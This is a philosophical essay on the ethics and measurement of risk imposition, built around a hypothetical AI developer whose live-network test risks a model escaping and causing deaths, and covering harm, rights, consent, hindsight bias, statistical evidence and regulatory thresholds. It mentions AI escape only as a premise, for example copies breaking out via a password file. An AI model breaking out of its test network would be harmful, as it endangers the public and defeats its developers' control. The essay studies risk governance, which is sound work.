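Stephen Perry (not the Perry who co-wrote *Negligence Without Harm*) denies that risk is a harm. One of his arguments, which the student law review *Lex Loci 2013* summarises, concerns what risk is. In a deterministic universe, the position of the bullet settled in advance that the sleeper would live. Somebody with full information would have known this and found no interest of hers that the game set back. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if injuries and other bad outcomes are the only harms that deserve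 compensation. Bowen agrees with Perry that risk is not a harm, but he notes that someone can know everything relevant about a gamble beforehand without knowing how it will end. Perry's argument also makes it hard to explain why a third housemate may wrestle the gun away, since somebody with full information would know that the sleeper needed no protection.

Bowen also objects to Finkelstein on the ground that people mostly want to be safe because they want to stay unhurt, and the sleeper did stay unhurt. Similarly, someone who hopes for snow only so he can ski gains nothing from it if he never goes skiing.

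He also argues that the view overstates the harm in some injuries. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and somebody exposes Ava to a 50% chance of it and Ben to a 25% chance. Both get the shock. If risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, Ava has suffered 150 units and Ben 125, although the same thing happened to them. Finkelstein answers that an actual injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each has suffered 100. But the risk had already done Ava 50 units of harm and Ben 25, so the shock must have added only 50 for Ava and 75 for Ben. The shock would then have done less harm to the person who was more likely to get it, which is odd.

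Even if Finkelstein can answer these objections, her view gives each person Alder exposed very little. If a death is valued at $5 million, as before, a one-in-a-million chance of dying is valued at $5. The total across everyone exposed is $2 billion, but few people would bother to complain about $5.

Maheshwari (2021) argues that risk is plausibly a harm only when it has harmful consequences, such as distress. On this view, Alder would have harmed none of the patients, because they never heard about the test and so were not distressed by it. But any company could avoid causing this harm by keeping its risky tests secret, which suggests that distress is not the main thing wrong with them.

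### Traps and safe options

In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) says that imposing a risk affects a person's autonomy, which depends on having a range of worthwhile options. He compares a risk to a trap. The trap may never catch anybody, but it takes away the option of stepping safely on that spot, even from people who don't know it is there.

This applies to some of the people Alder exposed. A patient who scheduled an operation for the day of the test believed she was choosing among several safe dates, but the one she chose was less safe than she thought.

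The sleeper is a harder case. She is not choosing anything while she sleeps, and Bowen asks which valuable option the game took from her. Death would have taken all of them, but she only ran a risk of that. Bowen adds that it would be just as wrong to play the game on a baby, who has no autonomy to lose. Oberdiek concedes that not every risk meaningfully reduces a person's options, and gives the example of a trap in a remote forest, which makes no difference to his life in the city. Alder's one-in-a-million risk may have been like that trap for a healthy person who spent the day of the test at home. On Oberdiek's account, then, the patient has a much stronger complaint than most people on the continent.

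### Other people's power

Maheshwari and Nyholm think the problem lies in the relationship between the person who imposes a risk and the person who bears it. They draw on republican political philosophy, which holds that people are dominated, and therefore unfree, when somebody else can interfere with their choices at will and with impunity. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

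One example comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Companies had moved such experiments to Arizona from states with stricter rules, such as California, and nothing required them to consult the residents.

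Domination explains the sleeper's complaint well, since her life depended for a moment on her housemate's whim. The account seems at first to cover too much, because drivers and even frisbee players also put strangers at some risk without asking. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the benefits of driving and frisbee usually outweigh this small element of domination. The account also covers too little, because domination in this sense is a wrong between adults and so can't explain why it is wrong to impose risks on babies or pet dogs. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest in response that imposing risks may be wrong for different reasons in different cases.

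Domination doesn't depend on what the powerful party actually does, which is a more awkward consequence for anyone judging developers. A developer that is free to run any test it likes and always chooses the sealed network resembles the kind master, and the patients still depend on its goodwill. They can reasonably object to the arrangement, but it would be strange to blame the developer for it. Alder did use its power, which makes the complaint against it stronger. Still, Maheshwari and Nyholm mostly recommend public remedies, such as creating institutions that check the power of those who impose risks and giving the people exposed a say. They doubt that money would be enough, since people can accept a payment and remain just as dependent.

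### If every risk violates a right

Perhaps the sleeper has a right that others not impose risks on her. But almost everything people do imposes some risk on somebody. If every such risk violates a right, nobody may drive a car or even, as Smith observes, make toast, because the toaster might start a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) considers a man who carelessly throws a log into the highway. A neighbour who walks that way to work sees the log in time. If the man infringed the neighbour's right not to be put at risk, he seems also to have infringed the same right of somebody in Hong Kong, who might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. Thomson considers limiting the right to high risks, but she asks how high a risk must be to count, and doubts that the question has an answer when the log might have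 caused anything from a bruise to a broken neck.

Smith describes two cases in which a fixed limit gives the wrong answer. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000. Somebody could put one bullet in one of 100,000 revolvers, pick a revolver at random and fire it at a sleeper without infringing her right, because her risk would be about one in 600,000. In the other case, which Smith takes from David McCarthy, dumping toxic waste in a pond exposes one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand risk. Dumping it in a river exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each, and is likely to harm at least one of them, but under the limit only dumping it in the pond infringes anybody's right.

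Alder's test is like the river. Each inhabitant's risk is below the limit, so nobody can complain under a right against high risks, even though 400 deaths are expected. This changes if the possible disaster is human extinction, because a 1% chance that everyone dies is a 1% chance of death for each person, ten thousand times the risk that Alder's test imposed on the average inhabitant.

McCarthy's own solution is that every imposed risk infringes a right, but good enough reasons can justify infringing it, as when someone takes another person's drug to avoid dying. Smith replies that a right can't be worth much if wanting toast is a good enough reason to infringe it. McCarthy also suggests that roulette is worse than toast because the player intends to impose the risk. But suppose somebody offers to make you toast if you fire one of the 100,000 revolvers at a sleeper. Accepting would be appalling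 even though you want only the toast. Alder's managers likewise wanted test results and had no wish to endanger hospitals, but this hardly excuses them.

Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can give an adequate account of the threshold. Thomson avoids the problem by explaining why roulette is wrong without supposing that the victim had such a right against the player. She thinks it is wrong because it imposes a high risk of death and nothing in the circumstances makes that permissible. Throwing the log poses little danger to any one passer-by. She thinks it is wrong because dumping logs on the highway is illegal, and it is illegal partly because the road would become much more dangerous if everybody could do it. If the town had set aside a stretch of road for dumping,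 throwing a log there would not have been wrong.

If Alder's test is like the log, it is wrong only because a rule prohibits live-network tests, and a developer that runs one before the rule exists does nothing wrong. That seems too lenient, because Alder's single test carried 400 expected deaths, while one log does little to make a highway dangerous. A follower of Thomson could say that that many expected deaths make the test wrong even without a rule. But the inhabitants would still have no claim of their own on her view, and the public would only have a good reason to prohibit such tests.

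### A fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, keeps the right not to be put at risk and asks when something overrides it. He argues that it isn't enough for the total benefits to outweigh the total risks, because a factory could then endanger its neighbours whenever the rest of the country gained more. Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it is too strict. You gain nothing from a stranger's drive across town, so under that rule you could forbid it.

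But you may gain from a system in which everybody is allowed to drive. People can also exchange different risks. You might live near a factory whose products you never use, while the people who use them live near a factory that supplies you. Hansson also requires the system to be fair, because a system could give one class all the dangerous jobs and still leave that class slightly better off than it would be otherwise. His final rule is that others may expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination.

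Hansson's rule permits ordinary driving and forbids roulette, even with 100,000 revolvers. Under this rule, Alder must show that the test was worthwhile overall and also have reasons for exposing each particular person. Whether it has those reasons depends partly on who decided, who gained and who was exposed. Hansson (2018) uses these three roles in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, and Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply them to AI systems, including driverless taxis.

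| Activity | Who decides | Who gains | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Each driver | Drivers and anyone who relies on the roads | All road users, including the drivers |
| A driverless taxi service | The company, within the regulator's limits | The company and its passengers | Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers |
| Alder's quick test | Alder's managers | Alder, and customers who get the model three weeks sooner | 400 million people |

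Drivers can accept risk from one another in exchange for imposing roughly the same risk themselves. Almost nobody outside a few companies could endanger a continent's hospitals, so the inhabitants can't impose a similar risk on Alder. They would have to accept the risk from Alder in exchange for some other benefit.

The risk might be worthwhile for some of them, since somebody whose illness the new model helps to diagnose three weeks sooner gains much more than $5. But people who never use the model gain nothing, and all of them would suffer from a blackout even if they survived it. Alder also can't defend the test by pointing to everything AI may do for medicine, because using the sealed network would have brought the same benefits three weeks later with almost no danger. The only benefit of taking the risk is speed, and most of that benefit goes to the company that made the decision, so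 the other people exposed to the risk don't seem to get a fair share.

Exchange works even less well for the largest risks. In criticising cost-benefit calculations, Hansson notes that losses from small accidents average out over many decisions, but the losses from a nuclear war cannot. A better bargain later could not compensate people for extinction either.

### Could everyone consent?

Alder might have a good defence if the inhabitants had agreed to the test. Hansson points out that if everyone exposed to a risk must actually consent to it, each of them has a veto. You could stop your neighbours from driving, they could stop you from heating your house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates".

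Häggström thinks the kind of informed consent that doctors ask of patients doesn't suit projects that affect whole societies, but that AI companies still may not go ahead without democratic consent from the whole population. This would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. When he wrote, in August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

Collective consent would do more to answer the complaint about domination than to show that each person had accepted the risk. A vote binds even those who lose it, and voters in Alder's country cannot consent for hospital patients across the border. The voters would also need to know about the danger, which in Alder's case appeared only in the engineers' estimate.

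### What the inhabitants can ask for

Suppose one of the inhabitants learns of the test years later and complains to Alder. On Finkelstein's view, she could say the test harmed her slightly, and on Oberdiek's, she could object if it made one of her real options less safe. Hansson gives her a better complaint, that Alder made her bear a risk without offering her a fair exchange. She can make this complaint even if she stayed healthy, never worried and lost nothing.

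Maheshwari and Nyholm would also support her, though much of her complaint would be about the laws that left Alder free to choose. Thomson's approach supports public regulation but gives her no personal claim. Perry's argument leads to the same result if only harm can justify a complaint, but someone who agrees with him that risk is not a harm can still accept Hansson's rule.

The inhabitant can complain without demanding money. Douglas and colleagues distinguish being liable to compensate people from being accountable to them, which means having to explain a decision. They hold that whoever decides to take a risk may be accountable to everyone exposed to it. Scheuerman's case against compensation doesn't rule this out, so she can ask why three weeks were worth the danger to her, even if no court would award her the $5.

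## Working out how large the risk was

A real inquiry into a test like Alder's has to estimate the risk itself, because there is no agreed figure of 1%. It often does this years after the decision, and the developer usually disputes the estimate. The inquiry also has to decide whether to measure the actual risk, the risk the evidence indicated or the risk the developer believed it was taking, because these can be very different.

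### Fact, evidence and belief

A review of Michael Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells his example of a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A would be best for him, Jill believes drug B would be best, and the evidence available to her favours drug C. If Jill's duty depends on the facts, she ought to prescribe A, and if it depends on her beliefs, she ought to prescribe B. Zimmerman thinks it depends on the evidence, so she ought to prescribe C.

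A small change to Alder's case produces the same split. Suppose the model had a hidden fault that would have stopped it from ever leaving the network. The engineers, who didn't know about the fault, reported a 1% chance of escape. The chief executive skimmed their report and believed the chance was one in a million. The number of expected deaths from the quick test was then zero given the fault, 400 based on the engineers' evidence and 0.04 based on the chief executive's belief.

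The philosopher Frank Jackson devised the best-known case against making duty depend on the facts, which Mason discusses in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*. A doctor, Jill, must choose between three drugs. One will almost certainly relieve her patient's condition without curing it. Of the other two, one would cure him and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the partial remedy, even though she knows another drug would do more good. A developer that picks the sealed copy of the network is in a similar position, since it can be 99% sure that the quick test would have gone well and saved three weeks. If duty depended on the facts, careful developers would nearly always be doing wrong and could be almost certain of it.

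If risk were measured by the developer's beliefs, a company whose managers never read a safety report would count as imposing hardly any risk, and a company could make a test count as safer by putting someone more optimistic in charge of it. Beliefs still matter to blame. Zimmerman holds that whether an act is wrong depends on the evidence, while whether the agent is blameworthy depends on what the agent believed.

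The weak point in his view is the word "available". He says that available evidence is evidence the agent can and ought to use, but admits that he does not know exactly what "can" and "ought" mean here. An inquiry can use a rougher test and compare the time and effort needed to find something out with what was at stake. If two days of trials on an isolated machine would have shown that the model could break out, and Alder skipped them, the inquiry should treat the result as available, because two days is very little time for a danger of that size. If only a five-year research programme could have shown it, the result was not available. But Alder could still have known that it lacked this knowledge, and a company that has no means of finding out how dangerous its test is has no grounds for a low estimate.

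### Rebuilding the estimate

Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, treats the probability of an event, given some evidence, as how confident a conscientious reasoner with a good grasp of statistics would be that it would happen. This reasoner spends time looking for data, discards what is poor or irrelevant, and asks how the rest applies to the case. An inquiry should try to reproduce this reasoner's estimate, and can approximate the process in five steps.

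1. Fix the date of the decision. This is usually the day on which somebody with authority approved the test. If the developer had later chances to call it off, each of them is a further decision with its own date.
2. List what the developer knew on that date and what it could have found out cheaply, including published research, its own earlier test results and accidents at other companies.
3. Collect the developer's own risk assessments and any warnings from its staff. Drafts matter as much as final versions, because an objection may have disappeared between the two.
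4. Ask outside experts for their own estimates. Give them the file as it stood on the date of the decision and, where possible, keep the outcome out of it.
5. Record the whole range of estimates, with the reasons for each.

The third step is easiest when the developer has written a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Builders of nuclear plants and aircraft already write them. The developer normally prepares one before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, and has to start from the presumption that the system is unsafe. An inquiry that finds a safety case therefore has a dated record of how large the developer thought the risk was and why.

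An inquiry can also check whether a safety case still applied. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model. It allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for some extra training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must write a new case. If Alder had approved its test based on a case that had lapsed, the risk estimate in that case would be worth little.

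But whoever writes a safety case usually wants to conclude that the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues report criticism that such documents can give a false sense of assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. Warnings from staff are a useful check on them. Sometimes nobody will have written the danger down, and an inquiry shouldn't treat the missing record as an estimate that the risk was low. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

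Burri doubts that even the ideal reasoner could put a number on the risk of most individual acts. Suppose people in your country walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and these walks lead to 365 serious accidents. The average risk is one in a million per hour. But you are about to walk Faustus, a pit bull, and you have no way to adjust the average for the dog, the park and the time of day. A narrower group of walks would match yours more closely but provide less data.

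The same problem is worse for Alder's test. Software companies have tested programs on live networks for decades, mostly without hurting anyone, but very few of those programs could break into computers by themselves. If the inquiry counts only tests of models as capable as Alder's, it may find two or three. Burri concludes that moral principles shouldn't refer to the exact risk of an individual act. An inquiry doesn't have to go that far, because it can often reach a verdict from a range of estimates. If every defensible estimate of the quick test's risk lies between 0.1% and 5%, the expected deaths were between 40 and 2,000, and the inquiry should excuse Alder because of the vagueness only if 40 would have been acceptable.

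### When experts differ by a factor of a hundred

Published estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from effectively zero to 99.9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

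These figures concern the whole future of AI, so an inquiry into one test can't simply borrow them. They do show how much of an apparent disagreement can come from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many experts give no time limit, and that some mean extinction while others include permanent disempowerment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the participants who were worried about AI put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is about 0.3% a year, so somebody who says "20%" and somebody who says "0.3%" may agree. Timing also explains part of the real disagreement. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

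Suppose that two experts have answered exactly the same question about Alder's test, and one says 0.05% while the other says 5%. The low figure means 20 expected deaths and the high one means 2,000. It's tempting to settle on 0.5%, which is ten times the one and a tenth of the other, and gives 200. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected number of deaths is

(20 + 2,000) ÷ 2 = 1,010,

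or five times the apparent compromise. Even an inquiry that is 90% sure of the optimist should expect 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 218 deaths, about eleven times the optimist's own figure. A developer that heard both experts and planned around the lower estimate understated the risk badly, even if it had good reason to trust that expert more.

This way of averaging gives a lot of power to alarmists. If the inquiry gives 1% of the weight to somebody who is certain of disaster, that person alone adds 400 expected deaths. So the inquiry has to justify its weights. It can ask whether each expert has forecast well before, whether they had access to the model, and whether they can describe step by step how the disaster would happen. An expert who meets none of these criteria may deserve far less than 1%.

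The inquiry may not need to settle the dispute. If 20 expected deaths was too many to risk for three weeks, Alder did wrong whichever expert was right. If the verdict does depend on who was right, the inquiry should ask what the developer did when it learned of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from both sides of a disagreement to find out what was causing it. A developer could do something similar with two of its own engineers in an afternoon, then run whichever safe experiment they agreed would bring their views closer. Picking the more favorable estimate and carrying on is much harder to defend than that.

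### Judging after the result is known

The people on an inquiry usually know how the test turned out, and this distorts their estimates of the risk. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003) describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students got only the passage. Others also got a sentence, usually false, stating that one of the four outcomes had happened.

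Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. The estimate for a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who had read that the Gurkas won. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered several events, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The stated outcome also affected which facts students thought had mattered. Students who thought the British had won considered it important that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, but this seemed much less important to students who thought the British had lost.

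Fischhoff accepts that a result can itself be evidence, which could be a defence of these students and of the people who read only about Anna. In a second experiment, however, he asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the result, and their estimates for the stated outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. In a third, students tried to guess what other students had said without knowing the result, and overestimated by 8.7 points. An inquiry into what Birch's engineers should have foreseen has much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

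Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success, in 2021 with 890 participants, and failures in 2024 and 2025. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but there is other evidence that it exists. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, cite studies that found it among surgeons, physicians, nurses and voters.

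Kamin and Rachlinski's own experiment is closer to a real inquiry. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could catch under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so the city should hire an operator if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against hiring and a flood had damaged a bakery.

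| What the participants knew | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| No flood had happened yet | 24% (6 of 25) |
| A flood had happened | 58% (15 of 26) |
| A flood had happened, and the judge warned them about hindsight | 56% (14 of 25) |

Most of the participants at the trial found the city negligent for a decision that three-quarters of those at the planning meeting would have made. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that the planning group may have been the one that was wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. That possibility matters for AI developers, because the worst dangers of their work have never happened. The sample was also small, and the participants gave individual verdicts without discussing the case as a jury would.

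The judge's warning made almost no difference, although it asked participants to think of ways the flood might not have occurred. Earlier researchers had told people to try harder, rewarded them for unbiased answers and alerted them to the bias, and none of this worked either. Methods that did reduce the bias made participants do some work, such as giving reasons why another outcome might have occurred. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results for a pre-jury instruction, so a better warning may be possible. For now, writing out the other ending looks like a better remedy than a warning, provided that each member of Alder's board does it before giving an estimate.

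It would work even better to keep the result from the people who estimate the risk. Lawyers have proposed splitting trials so that jurors judge how careful the defendant was without hearing about the accident, but Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that anybody could keep jurors completely unaware of it. An inquiry could hardly hide the 40,000 deaths in Birch's case, but Alder's test is obscure enough that outside experts could estimate its risk without knowing how it ended, especially if the inquiry mixed its file with several others.

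Hindsight would probably help Alder as much as it would hurt Birch. Fischhoff describes another study, in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their predictions, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened, and lower ones to things they believed hadn't. Alder's engineers may sincerely remember that they were never very worried, which is a good reason to rely on their emails rather than their memories.

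An inquiry can still take the outcome into account later. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* treats outcomes as possible evidence of how likely they were beforehand, and criticizes courts for dealing with them in "a scattershot fashion". An inquiry can be more orderly if it first estimates the risk without the outcome, then adds the outcome as a separate piece of evidence. It then has to say how much weight that evidence deserves.

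### What a safe release proves

One clean test barely moved the regulator in the first section, and a longer run of them can prove surprisingly little too. Suppose an inquiry gives even odds to a 5% and a 0.1% risk of disaster per release. By the same use of Bayes' rule, one safe release lowers the probability that the risk is 5% to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.999) ≈ 0.49.

After twenty safe releases, the calculation becomes

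0.95²⁰ ÷ (0.95²⁰ + 0.999²⁰) ≈ 0.27.

If every release carries the same risk of an accident, and that risk is initially judged equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%, twenty releases without an accident would still leave more than a one-in-four chance that it is 5%. The estimated risk of the next release would be about 1.4%, fourteen times the lower figure. It would take 59 accident-free releases to bring the chance that the risk is 5% below one in twenty.

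Ruling out a 1% risk takes 299 clean tests, as before, and smaller risks require far more. If each trial has a probability *p* of going wrong, and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a risk of *p* at the usual 95% confidence level, a developer needs enough safe trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

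If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the risk of failure per trial is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take a developer running one trial a week almost 600 years. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues use a limit of one in 10 million per year for an accident that kills at least 1,000 people. Confirming that limit by observation would take about 30 million years without such an accident, which is impossible in practice.

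The rule of three requires trials that can fail independently. Running thousands of copies of a model at once to save time doesn't meet this requirement, because the copies have the same weaknesses. If one copy would break out of the network when it came across a certain kind of password file, they all would, and running 30,000 copies that never come across such a file doesn't test for that danger.

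Estimating risk from a track record also requires trials that carry the same risk, and developers keep changing the thing they test. A new model may be able to do something that no earlier model could, and that ability may be what makes it dangerous. If twenty lorries cross an old bridge safely, each heavier than the one before, that is good evidence that the bridge can hold a lorry as heavy as the twentieth, but much weaker evidence that it can hold a heavier one. A safety case that lapses when a model changes a lot addresses the same problem, because the developer has to write a new case and can't rely on the old model's record alone.

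The simple calculation above is therefore too favourable to a developer with twenty safe releases, because it treats all twenty as equally good evidence about the twenty-first. An engineer assessing the bridge would inspect the beams instead of counting lorries. The equivalent for an AI model is to test its capabilities in a sealed environment and check whether its safeguards hold against determined attempts to defeat them.

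### Disasters that leave no witnesses

If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records therefore make the worst disasters look rarer than they are. The paper is mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but a developer who says "AI has never come close to wiping us out" is open to the same objection.

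In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, an enormous eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 planets like Earth, we would expect 50 to have no eruption in that time, 5 to have one that people survive, and 45 to have one that kills everyone. People remain on 55 planets, and only 5 of those, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier, and they conclude that history can't be used to reliably estimate the risk of an event that would certainly kill everyone.

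In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. The 55 planets show what survivors should expect to find if they already know the risk is 50%. Real survivors have to infer the risk from the record, and their survival is part of the evidence. A species that repeatedly faced a 50% risk would almost certainly have died out by now.

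A short record is enough to show the difference. Suppose people look back over eleven periods of a million years and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. The probability of that history is

- 11 × 0.5¹¹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0005 if the risk per period is 50%, and
- 11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 if the risk is one in eleven.

The lower risk makes the record about 72 times more probable. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Once people know how many eruptions there were, the deadliness of eruptions gives them no further reason to think the record understates the risk.

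Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geology and can estimate the risk directly from the record, because her life never depended on Earth's volcanoes. A human with the same record should reach the same estimate, even though he could never have found a fatal eruption in his past. The shadow argument gets some of its appeal from comparisons with a fishing net that is useless for counting small fish because they all escape through its six-inch holes. Our survival differs from the net because it depends heavily on how dangerous the world is, while the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with what is in the pond.

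Thomas expects some resistance to his assumption that people should match their confidence to known chances even when the event affects how many people will ever exist. Philosophers who reject it may still see some merit in the anthropic shadow argument. If the assumption holds, his reply seems right, and survival counts as evidence of safety.

Humanity's survival so far is not necessarily strong evidence about the risk from AI. Thomas discusses a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall about humanity's 200,000 years on Earth. That record supports an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. This is reassuring about asteroids, but AI was absent for almost all of that time. On Thomas's view, someone who began by thinking a 5% and a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from AI equally likely should still give the 5% figure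 a probability of 38% after ten years of survival. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, those ten years should not reassure anyone.

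## How much risk is too much

Suppose Alder has a new model, much more capable than its last. An inquiry estimates, and nobody disputes, that releasing it carries a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which amounts to eight million expected deaths. Another year of safety work would lower the chance to 0.01% but cost Alder $20 billion in lost sales. Alder releases the model at once, and nothing goes wrong.

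To decide whether Alder did wrong, the inquiry still needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Courts often compare the danger with the burden of avoiding it, while safety regulators tend to set numerical limits. Some people think nobody should risk everyone's lives, however large the benefit.

### Weighing the danger against the cost

The best-known legal test comes from an American case about a barge, the *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York Harbor in 1944 and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. He wrote in 1947 that this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner owes the precaution if

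B < P × L.

The drawbridge experiment in the previous section used the same reasoning. If a precaution makes an accident less likely but doesn't rule it out, P is the amount by which the probability falls. For Alder's release, with each death valued at $5 million as before, the right-hand side is

0.0009 × 8 billion × $5 million = $36 trillion.

The extra year would have cost $20 billion, so Alder had a duty to take it. That would be true even if the inquiry had overestimated the risk a thousandfold.

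The quick test from the first section is easier to justify under Hand's formula. The test's 400 expected deaths come to $2 billion, so the formula would allow it if waiting three weeks would have cost Alder $3 billion. A company could then put more lives at risk the more money it stood to make, which few people would accept.

British safety law deals with this by weighting the comparison in favour of safety. Companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator, explained the rule in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document for its inspectors of chemical plants and similar sites. An operator that leaves out a sensible precaution must show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE mentions a suggestion that the cost may have to reach ten times the benefit to count as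 grossly disproportionate, though nobody had settled how this factor should rise with the risk. With a factor of ten, Alder would have had to run the sealed test unless the three weeks cost it more than $20 billion.

HSE also holds that some risks are intolerable, and that an operator must reduce them almost regardless of cost. This rule requires a limit on risk that doesn't depend on what safety costs.

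### Fixed limits

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives such limits in its 2026 draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable. Inspectors stop looking for improvements when that risk is below 1 in a million. Accidents that could kill 100 or more people have a separate limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for each site. The final version is due in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

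For other industrial sites, British officials have treated the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a 1988 American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

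The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the risk from a reactor with the risks that people living nearby already face. The possibility of a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of fatal cancer.

If Alder makes one such release a year, it compares with these limits as follows.

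| Standard | Limit | Alder's release |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 10 times the limit |
| UK nuclear, accident killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 100 times the limit |
| UK industrial sites, accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 5 times the limit |
| US aviation, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | As much risk as a million flight-hours |
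| US nuclear, sudden death of a neighbour | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | 2,000 times the limit, if other accidents kill one person in 2,000 a year |

The release exceeds every limit for the public. A 0.1% chance that everyone dies gives each person a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, a risk ONR tolerates only for workers.

The limits on large accidents are also much too lenient for this case, because they are the same for 100 deaths as for eight billion. In its own calculations, HSE assumes that the tolerable probability of an accident falls tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. Extending that rule from 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year to eight billion deaths gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. The risk from Alder's release is 800 million times that limit. But nobody designed the rule for extinction, and no developer could show that its risk was that low.

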